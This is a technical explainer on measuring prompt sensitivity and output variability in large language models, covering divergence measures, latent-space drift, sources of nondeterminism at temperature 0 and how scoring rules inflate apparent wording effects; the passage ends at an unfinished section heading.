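# Distributional divergence and latent-space drift as measures of output variability in large language models

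## What varies in a model's output, and how the variation is measured

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by predicting one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. A model may give two different replies to the same question, and rewording the question may produce a reply that contradicts both. Prompt sensitivity is the usual name for how strongly the output depends on wording that should not matter. Researchers study it by perturbing prompts. They introduce a paraphrase, a typo or a new template, usually in a way meant to keep the prompt's meaning, and compare the outputs before and after.

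Two families of measures quantify variation in a model's output. Distributional divergences compare the probabilities that a model assigns to its possible outputs under two different prompts. Measures of latent-space drift compare vectors, the lists of numbers that neural networks use to represent text, and calculate how far a representation has moved.

Much of the interest in distributional divergence and latent-space drift is practical. Checking an answer requires a known correct answer, which is unavailable for most questions people ask, but anyone with access to a model can measure how much its answers vary. If the unstable answers were mostly the wrong ones, instability could serve as a warning. Whether it can depends on what each metric measures, and metrics with the same name often measure different things.

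### From a prompt to an answer

A model first turns each token of the prompt into a vector and adds information about the token's position. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers called transformer blocks. In each block every position takes in information from the positions to its left and none from its right, and the vector that comes out is that token's hidden state at that layer. As Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, describe the last step, the model predicts the next token from the hidden state of the final position. An output layer converts this one vector into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the logits $z_i$ into probabilities:

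$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

A separate procedure, chosen by whoever runs the model, turns these probabilities into text. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, often after adjusting them. One adjustment divides the logits by a temperature before the softmax, so that a low temperature concentrates probability on the most probable tokens. Another, top-k sampling, discards all but the k most probable tokens. The chosen token is added to the text, and the process repeats for the next one.

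An answer can change for largely unrelated reasons. Under sampling, two runs can differ even when the probabilities are the same. Rewording the prompt changes the input vectors, and therefore the hidden states, logits and probabilities, but under greedy decoding the text changes only if a different token becomes the most probable at some position. Every later prediction is then based on different text, so the rest of the two answers may have little in common.

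### Tokens, whole answers and meanings

An output distribution is the set of probabilities that a model assigns to its possible outputs for a given prompt. For the next token this is a concrete object, a list of perhaps a hundred thousand numbers that add up to one, and the model computes it at every step. For a whole answer $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ to a prompt $x$, the probability is a product of next-token probabilities:

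$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, x)$$

Anyone with access to the token probabilities can calculate this product for any given answer. Calculating the whole distribution requires one such product for every answer the model could give. *Quantifying perturbation impacts for large language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2024) gives the number of possible answers as $|V|^L$ for a vocabulary of $|V|$ tokens and answers of exactly $L$ tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and answers of twenty tokens, that is about $10^{94}$ answers. If answers can be any length, the number is infinite.

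The remaining option is to draw samples. Most users see only one, which is very little evidence of how a model's output varies. For *Beyond One Output*, Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026) interviewed thirteen researchers who work with language models, one of whom complained that an output from one model could just as well have come from another. Some tasks don't require sampling. If a prompt asks for a label, such as "positive" or "negative", there are few possible answers, and an experimenter can read the model's choice from the logits. *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (2026) contrasts this method with letting the model write freely and searching its text for one of the labels.

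Even a complete distribution over answers would be awkward to use, since different strings can mean the same thing. In an example from Rauba and colleagues, a model may say either "Targeted radiation therapy is suggested" or "We suggest targeted radiation therapy". A reader would treat these as one recommendation, but the distribution counts them as separate outcomes with separate probabilities. A third level, the distribution over meanings, groups answers that mean the same thing and adds up their probabilities. Semantic entropy, a measure of uncertainty, is calculated from such groups. Grouping requires judgement, as one person interviewed by Reif and colleagues found when she asked a model for stories about a boy and his pet. The plots varied, but nearly all the stories were about a boy named Joe and a dog named Fido, and she did not know whether to call them similar.

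### Four measures of divergence

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of a distribution $Q$ from a distribution $P$ is

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

The KL divergence of $P$ from $Q$ is the average, over outcomes drawn from $P$, of the logarithm of the outcome's probability under $P$ divided by its probability under $Q$. Nielsen (2025), in *Two tales for a geometric Jensen–Shannon divergence*, informally describes it as the information lost when $Q$ is used in place of $P$. It is measured in nats with natural logarithms and in bits with base-2 logarithms; one nat is about 1.44 bits. KL is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and it has no upper limit. Swapping $P$ and $Q$ generally changes the value, so a report of a KL value should state the direction.

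KL is infinite when $P$ assigns some probability to an outcome and $Q$ assigns it none. The softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so in principle this cannot happen between two next-token distributions taken directly from a model. It happens easily after top-k truncation, or when someone estimates probabilities by counting samples. If an answer appears once in twenty samples for one prompt and never in twenty for the other, the KL between the two sets of counts is infinite in one direction, however similar the underlying distributions are.

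The Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence avoids this by comparing each distribution with the average of the two:

$$\mathrm{JS}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + Q)$$

The average $M$ gives nonzero probability to every outcome that $P$ or $Q$ allows, so the JS divergence is always defined, as *Metrization of powers of the Jensen-Shannon divergence* (2023) notes. It is also symmetric. Because $M(x)$ is at least half of $P(x)$ and at least half of $Q(x)$, no ratio in the formula exceeds 2, so the JS divergence never exceeds log 2 (0.693 nats, or one bit). Its square root is a metric, so going from one distribution to another through a third is never shorter than going directly.

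Total variation is simpler than either. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities, it is symmetric, and it runs from 0 to 1. Gibbs and Su (2002), in *On choosing and bounding probability metrics*, warn that some authors leave out the factor of one half, which doubles every value. They also interpret total variation as the smallest achievable probability that an outcome drawn from $P$ differs from one drawn from $Q$, when the two draws may be linked in any way that keeps each distribution intact.

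KL, JS and total variation ignore how similar two distinct outcomes are. If a model always gives the first wording of the radiation recommendation under one prompt and always the second under another, KL is infinite, JS is at its maximum of log 2 and total variation is 1. The values would be the same if the second prompt had always produced advice to do nothing. The Wasserstein distance takes similarity into account. It is the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn $P$ into $Q$, where the user supplies the distance between any two outcomes. With a distance based on meaning, the two wordings would be close together and the Wasserstein distance would be small. It is symmetric, and its upper limit is the largest distance between any two outcomes. Its values depend on the distance chosen, so results from two studies that use different encoders to compare texts are not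 on the same scale.

*On the Usefulness of Embeddings, Clusters and Strings for Text Generator Evaluation* (2022) shows that if all strings are sorted into clusters, the KL over strings equals the KL over clusters plus the average KL within clusters. Grouping strings therefore never increases the divergence. If each cluster contains answers with the same meaning, the second term is the part of the divergence due to wording alone. For example, suppose a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.9 and "It is Paris" with probability 0.1, and a new template reverses these probabilities. The KL over strings is about 1.76 nats, but the KL over meanings is zero.

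### Two small cases

Imagine a question with two possible one-token answers, A and B. Under the original prompt the model gives A a probability of 0.51 and B 0.49. After a rewording, A has 0.49 and B has 0.51. The KL divergence of the new distribution from the old is

$$0.51 \ln\frac{0.51}{0.49} + 0.49 \ln\frac{0.49}{0.51} \approx 0.0008 \text{ nats}$$

which is close to nothing, and yet the greedy answer has flipped from A to B. Now let the original probabilities be 0.99 and 0.01, and let the rewording change them to 0.70 and 0.30:

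$$0.99 \ln\frac{0.99}{0.70} + 0.01 \ln\frac{0.01}{0.30} \approx 0.31 \text{ nats}$$

This divergence is almost four hundred times as large, but the greedy answer is still A. No other measure in the table below ranks the two cases differently.

| Measure | Symmetric | Range | 0.51/0.49 to 0.49/0.51 | 0.99/0.01 to 0.70/0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL, new from old | no | 0 to infinity | 0.0008 nats | 0.31 nats |
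| KL, old from new | no | 0 to infinity | 0.0008 nats | 0.78 nats |
| JS | yes | 0 to 0.693 nats | 0.0002 nats | 0.098 nats |
| Total variation | yes | 0 to 1 | 0.02 | 0.29 |
| Wasserstein, if A and B lie at distance *d* | yes | 0 to *d* | 0.02 *d* | 0.29 *d* |
| Greedy answer | | | changes | stays |

*How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) uses the margin, which is the difference between the log probabilities of the two leading tokens. The greedy answer flips only if a shift against the leading token is larger than the margin. In the near-tie, the margin is 0.04 nats and the rewording moves it by 0.08. In the confident case, the margin is 4.60 nats, so a shift of 3.75 is not enough to flip the answer. Near-ties occur in practice. In Felicio's data, with logits stored at 16-bit precision, the top two tokens were exactly tied at a median of 1.16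 per cent of greedy steps.

A user who samples sees the opposite. In the near-tie, at most two answers in a hundred change if the draws are paired to keep as many answers as possible the same, and nobody would notice. In the confident case, answer B goes from one reply in a hundred to thirty. The divergences are a fair description of sampling, and mislead only if read as counts of changes in a greedy answer.

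The relation between divergence and changes in the top token is more regular over many positions, because positions where the top token leads narrowly and those where it leads widely average out. Felicio compared 19 open models with 802 copies altered by compression or added noise, feeding the same text to original and copy and counting the positions at which the top token changed. The share of changed tokens was close to the average total variation, with a median ratio of 1.05. Within one model and one collection of texts, the share also grew roughly with the square root of KL, but the factor varied about fourfold across pairings of model and texts, so KL values from different benchmarks cannot be compared directly. These figures come from altered models, not reworded prompts. Felicio's explanation for the ratio near one assumes small shifts with no preferred direction, which may not hold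 for a paraphrase.

Nobody can compute the sum in the KL formula for whole answers, so the usual approach is to sample answers from $P$ and average the log ratios. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, point out that this estimate is right on average but varies a great deal and can even be negative, which a true KL never is. In the confident case, ten draws from the original distribution will usually all be A, which gives an estimate of 0.35 nats. If one of the ten is B, which happens about one time in eleven, the estimate drops to −0.03. Amini and colleagues reduce the noise without changing how the answers are sampled. At each position in a sampled answer, they replace the drawn token's log ratio with the exact KL between the two next-token distributions given the preceding tokens, computed by summing over the vocabulary.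 Adding these values across positions gives an estimate that is still right on average and never varies more than the simple one.

### Distances between vectors, and four kinds of drift

For two vectors $u$ and $v$, the Euclidean distance $\|u - v\|$ is the length of the straight line between them. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between them,

$$\cos\theta = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

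and is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. Cosine distance usually means one minus this value. The two measures differ in how they treat length. A vector and its double have a cosine similarity of 1, although the Euclidean distance between them may be large. If one first scales all vectors to length 1, the difference disappears: the Euclidean distance is then $\sqrt{2 - 2\cos\theta}$, as Liu and Chu note, and either number can be worked out from the other. A cosine similarity of 0.9 corresponds to a distance of 0.45, and no two such vectors are more than 2 apart. Liu and Chu use the scaled distance for images in a vision network and the plain difference for prompts in a language model, so their figures for the two are not comparable.

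Papers use "latent drift", "representation drift" and similar names for at least four different movements.

One kind of latent-space drift is the distance between a model's hidden states for an original prompt and a reworded one, taken at the same layer and the same position (commonly the last). This kind of drift bears most directly on prompt sensitivity, because the model computes its next-token probabilities from the hidden state at the last position.

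Latent-space drift between layers is the distance between a token's hidden state at one layer and its hidden state at a later one, measured in a single pass on one prompt. Every input produces some drift because layers are meant to change the vector, so a large value does not by itself indicate variability. The distance is useful as a signal only if it differs between, for example, right and wrong answers.

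To measure drift between turns of a conversation, researchers compare, for example, the vector at the tenth turn with the vector at the first. The vectors may be hidden states of the model or come from a separate encoder. By the tenth turn the model's input has grown and the subject may have changed, so some of the movement is due only to the conversation continuing.

Drift can be measured between output texts in the space of an external encoder, a separate model that assigns each text a vector, called an embedding. Ideally, texts with similar meanings get nearby vectors. Rauba and colleagues compare answers by the cosine similarity of their embeddings before testing whether a perturbation has made a difference. The calculation uses nothing from inside the model that wrote the answers. If the encoder gives nearly the same vector to "the drug is safe" and "the drug is not safe", the drift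 will be small even though the answer has reversed.

None of these movements implies another. Two prompts can have distant hidden states and still lead to the same answer. Sampling twice from one prompt can also produce answers that are far apart in the encoder's space, even though the hidden state at the end of the prompt is the same in both runs.

### What each measure needs

Measuring drift between output texts requires only the texts and an encoder, so it works on commercial models that users reach through a website or an interface. Any measure based on counting answers also works on these models. For example, *What Did I Do Wrong?* (2024) computes a sensitivity score from the classes that a model predicts under different rephrasings, without needing correct labels. These measures require repeated sampling, and their estimates are rough when there are few samples.

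Computing KL, JS or total variation between next-token distributions requires the token probabilities, but many providers release none, or only those of the few most probable tokens. A partial list can be enough if it is not too short. Felicio computed divergences from the 64 most probable tokens, treating all the others as a single token, and the values over the full vocabulary were typically only 0.3 per cent larger for KL and 0.1 per cent larger for total variation. Comparing two prompts beyond the first token of the answer also requires feeding the model the same answer text after both, since otherwise the later distributions differ partly because the preceding answer text differs.

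Only someone who runs a model can access its hidden states, which in practice means the developer or anyone working with a model whose weights are public. Measures that also use gradients (the rates at which an output probability changes as a hidden state changes) require the weights and a further computation for each prompt.

### Variability, uncertainty and error

Variability is a difference between outputs, from run to run or from prompt to prompt. Uncertainty, in the sense that matters here, is the spread of one output distribution. The usual measure of it is Shannon entropy,

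$$H(P) = -\sum_x P(x) \log P(x)$$

which is zero when one outcome has all the probability and largest when all outcomes are equally likely. Ayadi, Daróczi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Scaling Laws for Quantized Large Language Models*, compute it for each next-token distribution and average over the answer. In the near-tie above, the entropy is 0.693 nats both before and after the rewording, practically the maximum for two outcomes, while the divergence is almost zero. The model is as undecided as it could be and the rewording has left it so. In the confident case the entropy rises from 0.06 to 0.61.

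The JS divergence relates the two notions, because it equals the entropy of the averaged distribution minus the average of the two entropies. In the confident case, the pooled answers to both prompts have an entropy of 0.43 nats. Of this, 0.33 is the average uncertainty under the two prompts taken separately, and the remaining 0.10 is variability due to the wording.

Error is a relation between an answer and the truth, and no calculation on outputs alone contains the truth. *POSIX* (2024), which proposes an index of prompt sensitivity, makes the point with a model that gives the same incorrect response under every variation of a prompt: its sensitivity is low. The converse also holds, since a model can spread its answers over several correct phrasings. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024), a study of compressed models, accordingly separates capability metrics, such as accuracy, from distance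 metrics, such as KL, which record only how far a model has moved from a baseline. (That study also counts "flips", but means answers that go from correct to incorrect or back, whereas Felicio's flips are changes of the top token, right or wrong.)

To test whether a measure of variability or uncertainty helps detect errors, researchers have the model answer questions with known answers, compute the measure for each response, and check whether wrong answers tend to score higher. The standard summary is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer scores higher than a randomly chosen correct one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 is chance, and a value below 0.5 means that correct answers tend to score higher. For example, if two wrong answers score 0.8 and 0.4 and three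 correct ones score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, the wrong answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so KL and its square root have the same AUROC, as do cosine distance and the matching Euclidean distance between vectors of length 1. AUROC also does not depend on the proportion of answers that are wrong. This makes it convenient for comparing detectors, but a high AUROC can make a detector look more useful than it is in practice. For example, if ten answers in a thousand are wrong, a detector that flags 80 per cent of wrong answers and 10 per cent of correct ones will flag eight wrong answers and 99 correct ones.

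The AUROC of a detector also does not follow the accuracy of the model. Ayadi and colleagues tested Llama models of 1 to 70 billion parameters on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, at full precision and after quantization, which stores a model's parameters in fewer bits. Accuracy rose steadily with the total number of bits in the model. The AUROC of entropy as a detector of mistakes peaked at moderately sized models with 4 bits per parameter and was lower for larger models.

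## Variation caused by repeated runs and by scoring methods

A model may answer two wordings of a question differently for reasons other than the wording. Its answers might also vary across repeated runs of the same wording. Or the two answers may mean the same thing, but the scoring procedure marks one right and the other wrong. In some experiments, these two effects account for most of the apparent prompt sensitivity.

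### Repeated runs of the same prompt

Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, measured how often two small models change their answer when the prompt stays the same. The models were gpt-4o-mini, which runs on OpenAI's servers, and Llama 3.1 8B, an open model that Nicholson ran on a single GPU. The prompts included requests for a summary of a well-known novel, advice on starting a vegetable garden and a haiku about rain. Nicholson sent each prompt to each model 20 or 30 times, at temperatures 0 and 0.7, and also ran perturbed versions with synonyms or small rephrasings.

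The main measure is the number of distinct answers divided by the number of runs. The second is Jaccard similarity, which is the number of distinct tokens two answers share divided by the number of distinct tokens that occur in either, averaged over all pairs of answers.

| Model | Temperature | Prompt | Distinct answers / runs | Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | 0 | unchanged | 0.24 | 0.89 |
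| gpt-4o-mini | 0 | perturbed | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | unchanged | 0.09 | 0.97 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | perturbed | 0.27 | 0.79 |
| gpt-4o-mini | 0.7 | unchanged | 0.99 | 0.52 |
| gpt-4o-mini | 0.7 | perturbed | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.7 | unchanged | 0.99 | 0.47 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.7 | perturbed | 1.00 | 0.40 |

At temperature 0, perturbing the prompts more than doubled the fraction of distinct answers for gpt-4o-mini and nearly tripled it for Llama. Wording therefore has an effect beyond run-to-run variation, but researchers who compared only one answer per wording would attribute both sources of variation to the wording. At temperature 0.7, the fraction can't show the effect of wording, because almost every run gives a new text anyway. Jaccard similarity still falls when the prompt changes, by 0.08 and 0.07 for the two models, compared with 0.26 and 0.18 at temperature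 0.

The fraction of distinct answers is never zero, since thirty identical answers still count as one distinct answer, or 0.03. Llama's 0.09 means two or three distinct texts per prompt, and gpt-4o-mini's 0.24 means five to seven. The fraction can be far from the probability that a second call gives a new answer, although Nicholson treats the two as roughly equal. If thirty runs split evenly between two texts, the fraction is 0.07, but two runs chosen at random differ about half the time. Both measures also compare surface text, so a changed comma counts as a new answer and a harmless paraphrase lowers the similarity.

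The gap between the two models is hard to interpret because they also ran on different systems. Llama's result is also puzzling because Nicholson ran the model locally, one prompt at a time and with fixed random seeds, which removes most of the known causes of variation at temperature 0.

### Why temperature 0 does not guarantee identical output

Setting the temperature to 0 makes decoding greedy, which removes the random sampling of tokens. *Randomness In Large Language Models* (Coqueret, Llull and colleagues, 2026) lists numerical rounding, expert routing and silent model updates as remaining sources of variation.

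Computers store numbers with limited precision, so rounding makes the result of a long addition depend on the order of the terms. The 16-bit format bfloat16, which many models use, can represent 256 and 258 but not 257. Adding 1 to 256 gives 256, and adding another 1 gives 256 again, but adding the two 1s first gives 258. Errors in a real model are usually much smaller in proportion, but a hidden state takes a great many additions to compute, and the GPU orders them for speed. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that changing the number or version of GPUs, or the batch size (the number of requests processed together), can change a model's greedy answers significantly. On a commercial service, the batch size depends on how many other people are using the model.

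A rounding error changes the text only when the two leading tokens are nearly tied, but near-ties are fairly common. At the median rate in Felicio's data, a 300-token answer contains three or four exact ties. Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer, are especially sensitive to rounding errors because an early difference can change the working and then the answer.

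In expert routing, a model has many parallel subnetworks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. A tiny change in the router's scores can send a token to a different expert, which changes the result by far more than the original rounding error. In a silent update, the provider replaces or modifies the model without changing its name.

The best demonstration of the batching effect comes from the company Thinking Machines Lab. As *GYROval* (2026) recounts, its researchers ran one prompt 1,000 times at temperature 0 on a large open model and got 80 different completions. They then replaced the GPU routines with versions that add in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 completions were identical. Settings that make a server deterministic cost about a third of its throughput, according to *GYROval*, and commercial interfaces offer no such guarantee. (The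 80 in 1,000 is not comparable with Nicholson's 0.24, because the fraction of distinct answers tends to fall as runs accumulate.)

Messina and Scotta (2026), in *Introducing Background Temperature to Characterise Hidden Randomness in Large Language Models*, propose expressing this residual variation as a temperature. They estimate the temperature at which an ideal system, with no randomness except sampling, would vary as much as the real one does at a nominal temperature of 0. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) suggests inspecting the token probabilities of a single run, which takes less computation than repeating the run many times.

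Many users of current commercial models can't choose temperature 0. In tests for *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Luna and two Claude 5.5 models rejected the temperature setting, while Google's Gemini models accepted a value but ignored it. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) describes sending GPT-5.5 a request with a temperature of 1.5, which the model does not support, and getting a normal answer with no error message. A paper may therefore report temperature 0 when the model was sampling at its default setting.

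Even where temperature 0 works as intended, it can raise the variance of the estimated score. *GYROval* cites Miller's warning about this, which gives the example of a true-or-false test where switching from temperature 1 to 0 raises the variance from 1/12 to 1/4. These values follow if the probability $p$ that the model answers correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. At temperature 1, a question's average score over many samples is $p$, which has a variance of 1/12. Greedy decoding scores 1 when $p$ is above one half and 0 otherwise, so its score is 0 or 1 with equal chance and has a variance of 1/4. A rewording that moves $p$ from just above one half to just below it therefore changes the greedy score from 1 to 0.

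### How far the variation reaches into scores

Differences in a model's text can change the score, but do not always do so. *The Price of an Explanation* (2026) describes an evolutionary search that calls a language model repeatedly to solve 120 tasks. Eight runs started from the same samples with the same random seed, so only the provider's responses could differ. Scores differed between runs on 23 of the 120 tasks, and under the strictest marking the number of solved tasks ranged from 58 to 64.

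Repetition helped less than one might expect. Some of the variation affected a whole run at once, with a standard deviation of 1.63 tasks, and repeating the search within a run could not average it out. Three repeats with a standard error of about 0.9 each gave

$$\sqrt{1.63^2 + \frac{0.9^2}{3}} \approx 1.71$$

and a thousand repeats would still have left 1.63. In another part of the experiment, four repetitions from one fixed set of starting samples had a standard deviation of only 0.19 tasks, but with fresh starting samples it was 2.24. Anyone who had repeated only the fixed version would have reported an error bar about a tenth of the right size.

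Teams that check whether models recommend a brand usually ask each question about five times and average the results, according to *Where Does the Noise Come From?* (Żatuchin, 2026). Five calls in quick succession average out sampling noise, but they don't measure how the answers would have differed under another server load or after a model update.

Coqueret and colleagues conclude that researchers should treat a model's outputs as draws from a distribution, not as fixed measurements, and that exact reproduction is generally impossible through a commercial interface. Running an open model locally gives more control, but the result still depends on the full hardware and software setup. They propose a reporting standard for articles and replication packages, and they illustrate the problem with sentiment labels for company filings, tracing how variation in the labels affects regressions that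 use them. The deployment record in *Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers* (2026) shows the kind of detail a reader needs to judge run-to-run variation. For five commercial systems, it lists the model names requested and returned, the three-minute window for all calls, and the settings sent, which did not include a temperature or a seed. It lists the providers' default sampling settings as unknown.

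### How much of the variance is due to the prompt

Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, divided the variation in a large set of answers among its sources. They gave 12 models a standard creativity exercise, thinking of uses for a plastic bottle, in 10 versions of the prompt, and collected 100 answers for every pair of model and prompt. An automatic scorer rated each answer's originality from 1 to 5, and the number of valid ideas in it gave its fluency. The statistical model for the score of run $r$ of model $m$ on prompt $p$ is

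$$Y_{mpr} = \mu + \alpha_m + \beta_p + (\alpha\beta)_{mp} + \epsilon_{mpr}$$

where $\mu$ is the overall mean, $\alpha_m$ a shift common to all answers from one model, and $\beta_p$ a shift common to all answers to one prompt. The term $(\alpha\beta)_{mp}$ allows a prompt to suit some models better than others, and $\epsilon_{mpr}$ is what still differs between runs with the same model and prompt. Each term has a variance, and the table gives its share of the total. The interaction share for fluency is the remainder after subtracting the other three.

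| Source of variance | Originality | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 40.94% | 51.25% |
| Prompt | 36.43% | 4.22% |
| Interaction of model and prompt | 12.07% | 10.83% |
| Repeated runs | 10.56% | 33.70% |

One could conclude from the same answers that prompts matter almost as much as the choice of model, or that they hardly matter, depending on what one scores.

For someone who uses a single model, the model's share of the variance is irrelevant, and the other three shares determine how much of a difference between two prompts is noise. If a user compares the fluency of one answer to each of two prompts, the expected squared difference is proportional to 4.22 + 10.83 + 33.70 = 48.75. Of this, 33.70, or 69 per cent, would remain if both answers were to the same prompt. For originality the figure is 18 per cent. Averaging several answers per prompt divides the 33.70 by the number of answers,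 so it takes ten answers per prompt to reduce the noise in fluency to 18 per cent.

The prompt's share for originality, 36.43 per cent, combines sensitivity to small changes in the prompt with responses to different instructions. Four of the ten prompts make small changes to the basic one, by altering its phrasing, format or order, or by adding typing errors. Five others use strategies that a model should follow, such as assigning it a highly creative persona or telling it to avoid generic ideas. The shares also depend on which models are included, since adding a very weak one would raise the share due to differences between models and lower all the others. The study covers one task with one object, chosen because it allows many different answers. Repeated runs may well have a smaller share on factual questions, where a model often concentrates its probability on one answer.

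### Scoring rules that exaggerate the effect of wording

Much of the evidence for prompt sensitivity comes from accuracy on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with known answers. In one case, relabelling the answer options from "A:" to "(1)" completely reversed the ranking of four open models on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) suspected that such results had more to do with the scoring than with the models.

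In log-likelihood scoring, the evaluator doesn't have the model generate text. It computes the probability that the model assigns to each answer option as a continuation of the prompt and takes the most probable option as the answer. This works if the model would have begun its reply with an option. But if the template leads it to begin with "The correct answer is", all the option labels have very low probabilities at that point, and the evaluator may be comparing 0.002 with 0.001. Which option scores higher can then depend more on the template's format than on the answer the model would choose.

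The second method, rigid answer matching, uses fixed rules to compare the text the model generates with the reference answer. For NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, the rule is word-level F1, the harmonic mean of the share of the response's words that occur in the reference and the share of the reference's words that occur in the response. If the reference is "his brother", the response "his brother" scores 1, but "It was his brother who did it" scores 0.44 because five of its seven words are not in the reference. A template that encourages full sentences will therefore lower the scores of correct answers.

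Hua and colleagues compared both methods with a judge model. They gave the judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, the question, the correct answer and the response, and used it to classify whether the response matched the correct answer in meaning. They tested seven models (four open ones of 7 to 9 billion parameters, and GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash) on six benchmarks. For each benchmark, they used GPT-4o to write 12 templates that varied the instructions, the answer format and the way of asking for a response.

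The largest change was for the open model Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge. With log-likelihood scoring, its accuracy ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 across the templates, with a standard deviation of 0.28. Random guessing among four options gives an accuracy of 0.25, so for some templates the log-likelihood score contained practically no information about what the model knew. With the judge, the mean accuracy was 0.90 and the standard deviation was 0.005. The paper also gives a range of 0.17 for the judge's scores, which is inconsistent with that standard deviation, because twelve values that span 0.17 have a standard deviation of at least 0.035. The scores of Qwen-2, another open model, did not vary much more under log-likelihood scoring than under the judge.

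Rankings also became more stable. For each pair of templates, Hua and colleagues ranked the models by accuracy and computed Spearman's correlation,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_k d_k^2}{K(K^2-1)}$$

where $d_k$ is the difference between model $k$'s two ranks and $K$ is the number of models. With four models, one swap of neighbours lowers $\rho$ from 1 to 0.8. The table gives the average over all pairs of templates. For the three multiple-choice sets, log-likelihood scores exist only for the four open models, so the fair comparison is between the first two columns of numbers.

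| Benchmark | Fixed rules | Judge, same models | Judge, all seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The last column looks better than the one before it partly because the three commercial models tend to be well ahead of the open ones, so much of the ranking stays the same across templates. Among the four open models on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, rankings still changed a good deal from one template to another, with an average of 0.50. For NarrativeQA, with one open model and the three commercial ones, the correlation rose from 0.59 to 0.87.

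The judge made no difference on MATH, where the fixed rules simplify the algebra and check whether two expressions are equivalent, so "1/2" and "0.5" count as the same answer. Fixed rules therefore don't always exaggerate prompt sensitivity. They do so when they count differences in form as differences in content, much as a KL divergence over strings is larger than one over meanings.

### One-word answers and free answers

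Shimgekar, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt PerturbAItions*, at first seem to contradict this. They found that adding a single word to the end of a question lowered accuracy in most of the seven models they tested. The word was polite ("please"), random ("banana") or insulting, with three levels of toxicity. The 900 questions came in equal numbers from ARC-Easy (elementary science), GSM8K (school arithmetic) and MMLU (academic subjects), and all had short reference answers. Each model had to answer with exactly one token, chosen by greedy decoding.

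Random words lowered accuracy most consistently. Accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60 for GPT-5-nano, from 0.59 to 0.46 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and from 0.24 to 0.16 for Gemma-2-2B, a small open model. Accuracy fell by a statistically significant amount in 24 of the 35 comparisons with the unchanged question (five types of word for each of seven models). More toxic words lowered accuracy further in four models. Polite words did not significantly improve accuracy in any of them.

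As a check, Shimgekar and colleagues repeated the test with free-form answers, and most of the effect disappeared. Only 4 of the 35 comparisons were significant, where one or two would be expected by chance. With a random word, Gemini's accuracy fell from 0.79 to 0.78, and GPT-5-nano's from 0.76 to 0.75. Significance was lost because the effects shrank, not because the sample was smaller, since the number of questions was the same. Qwen2.5-7B was an exception, and its accuracy still dropped from 0.38 to 0.34.

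Limiting the answer to one token has some of the same faults as log-likelihood scoring. The model can't recover from a bad start, show its working or choose another phrasing, and a word added at the end of the question comes right before the only token that counts. Position mattered for some models. Highly toxic words cut Gemma-2-2B's accuracy by 36 per cent of its original value when placed at the end of the question, but by 10 per cent when placed at the beginning. Qwen2.5-7B showed the reverse pattern, with a cut of 9 per cent at the end and 20 per cent at the beginning. The format also lowered accuracy in general. GPT-5-nano got only 37 per cent of the elementary science questions right with no words added, a score that reflects the test more than the model's knowledge of science.

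The one-token results are still evidence about the next-token distribution. In the open models, entropy rose with the toxicity of the words on all three benchmarks. Shimgekar and colleagues also traced the computation in three small models with attribution graphs, which estimate how much each internal feature contributes to the output. They called the features whose activation changed least across perturbations "core" and those whose activation changed most "variant". On ARC-Easy, variant-feature activation rose by 108 per cent with polite words and 163 per cent with highly toxic ones, while core-feature activation fell by roughly 30 to 40 per cent.

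Part of this contrast comes from the selection, since variant features are defined as those whose activation changes a lot. Influence on the output is a fairer test because it played no role in the selection. The gap there is small, with an average change of 49 per cent for variant features, 45 per cent for randomly chosen ones and 40 per cent for core ones. One of the three models, LLaMA-3.2-1B, showed no significant loss of accuracy even in the one-token test. The added words clearly change what happens inside these models, but they do not necessarily change the answer.

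### What a judge model can hide

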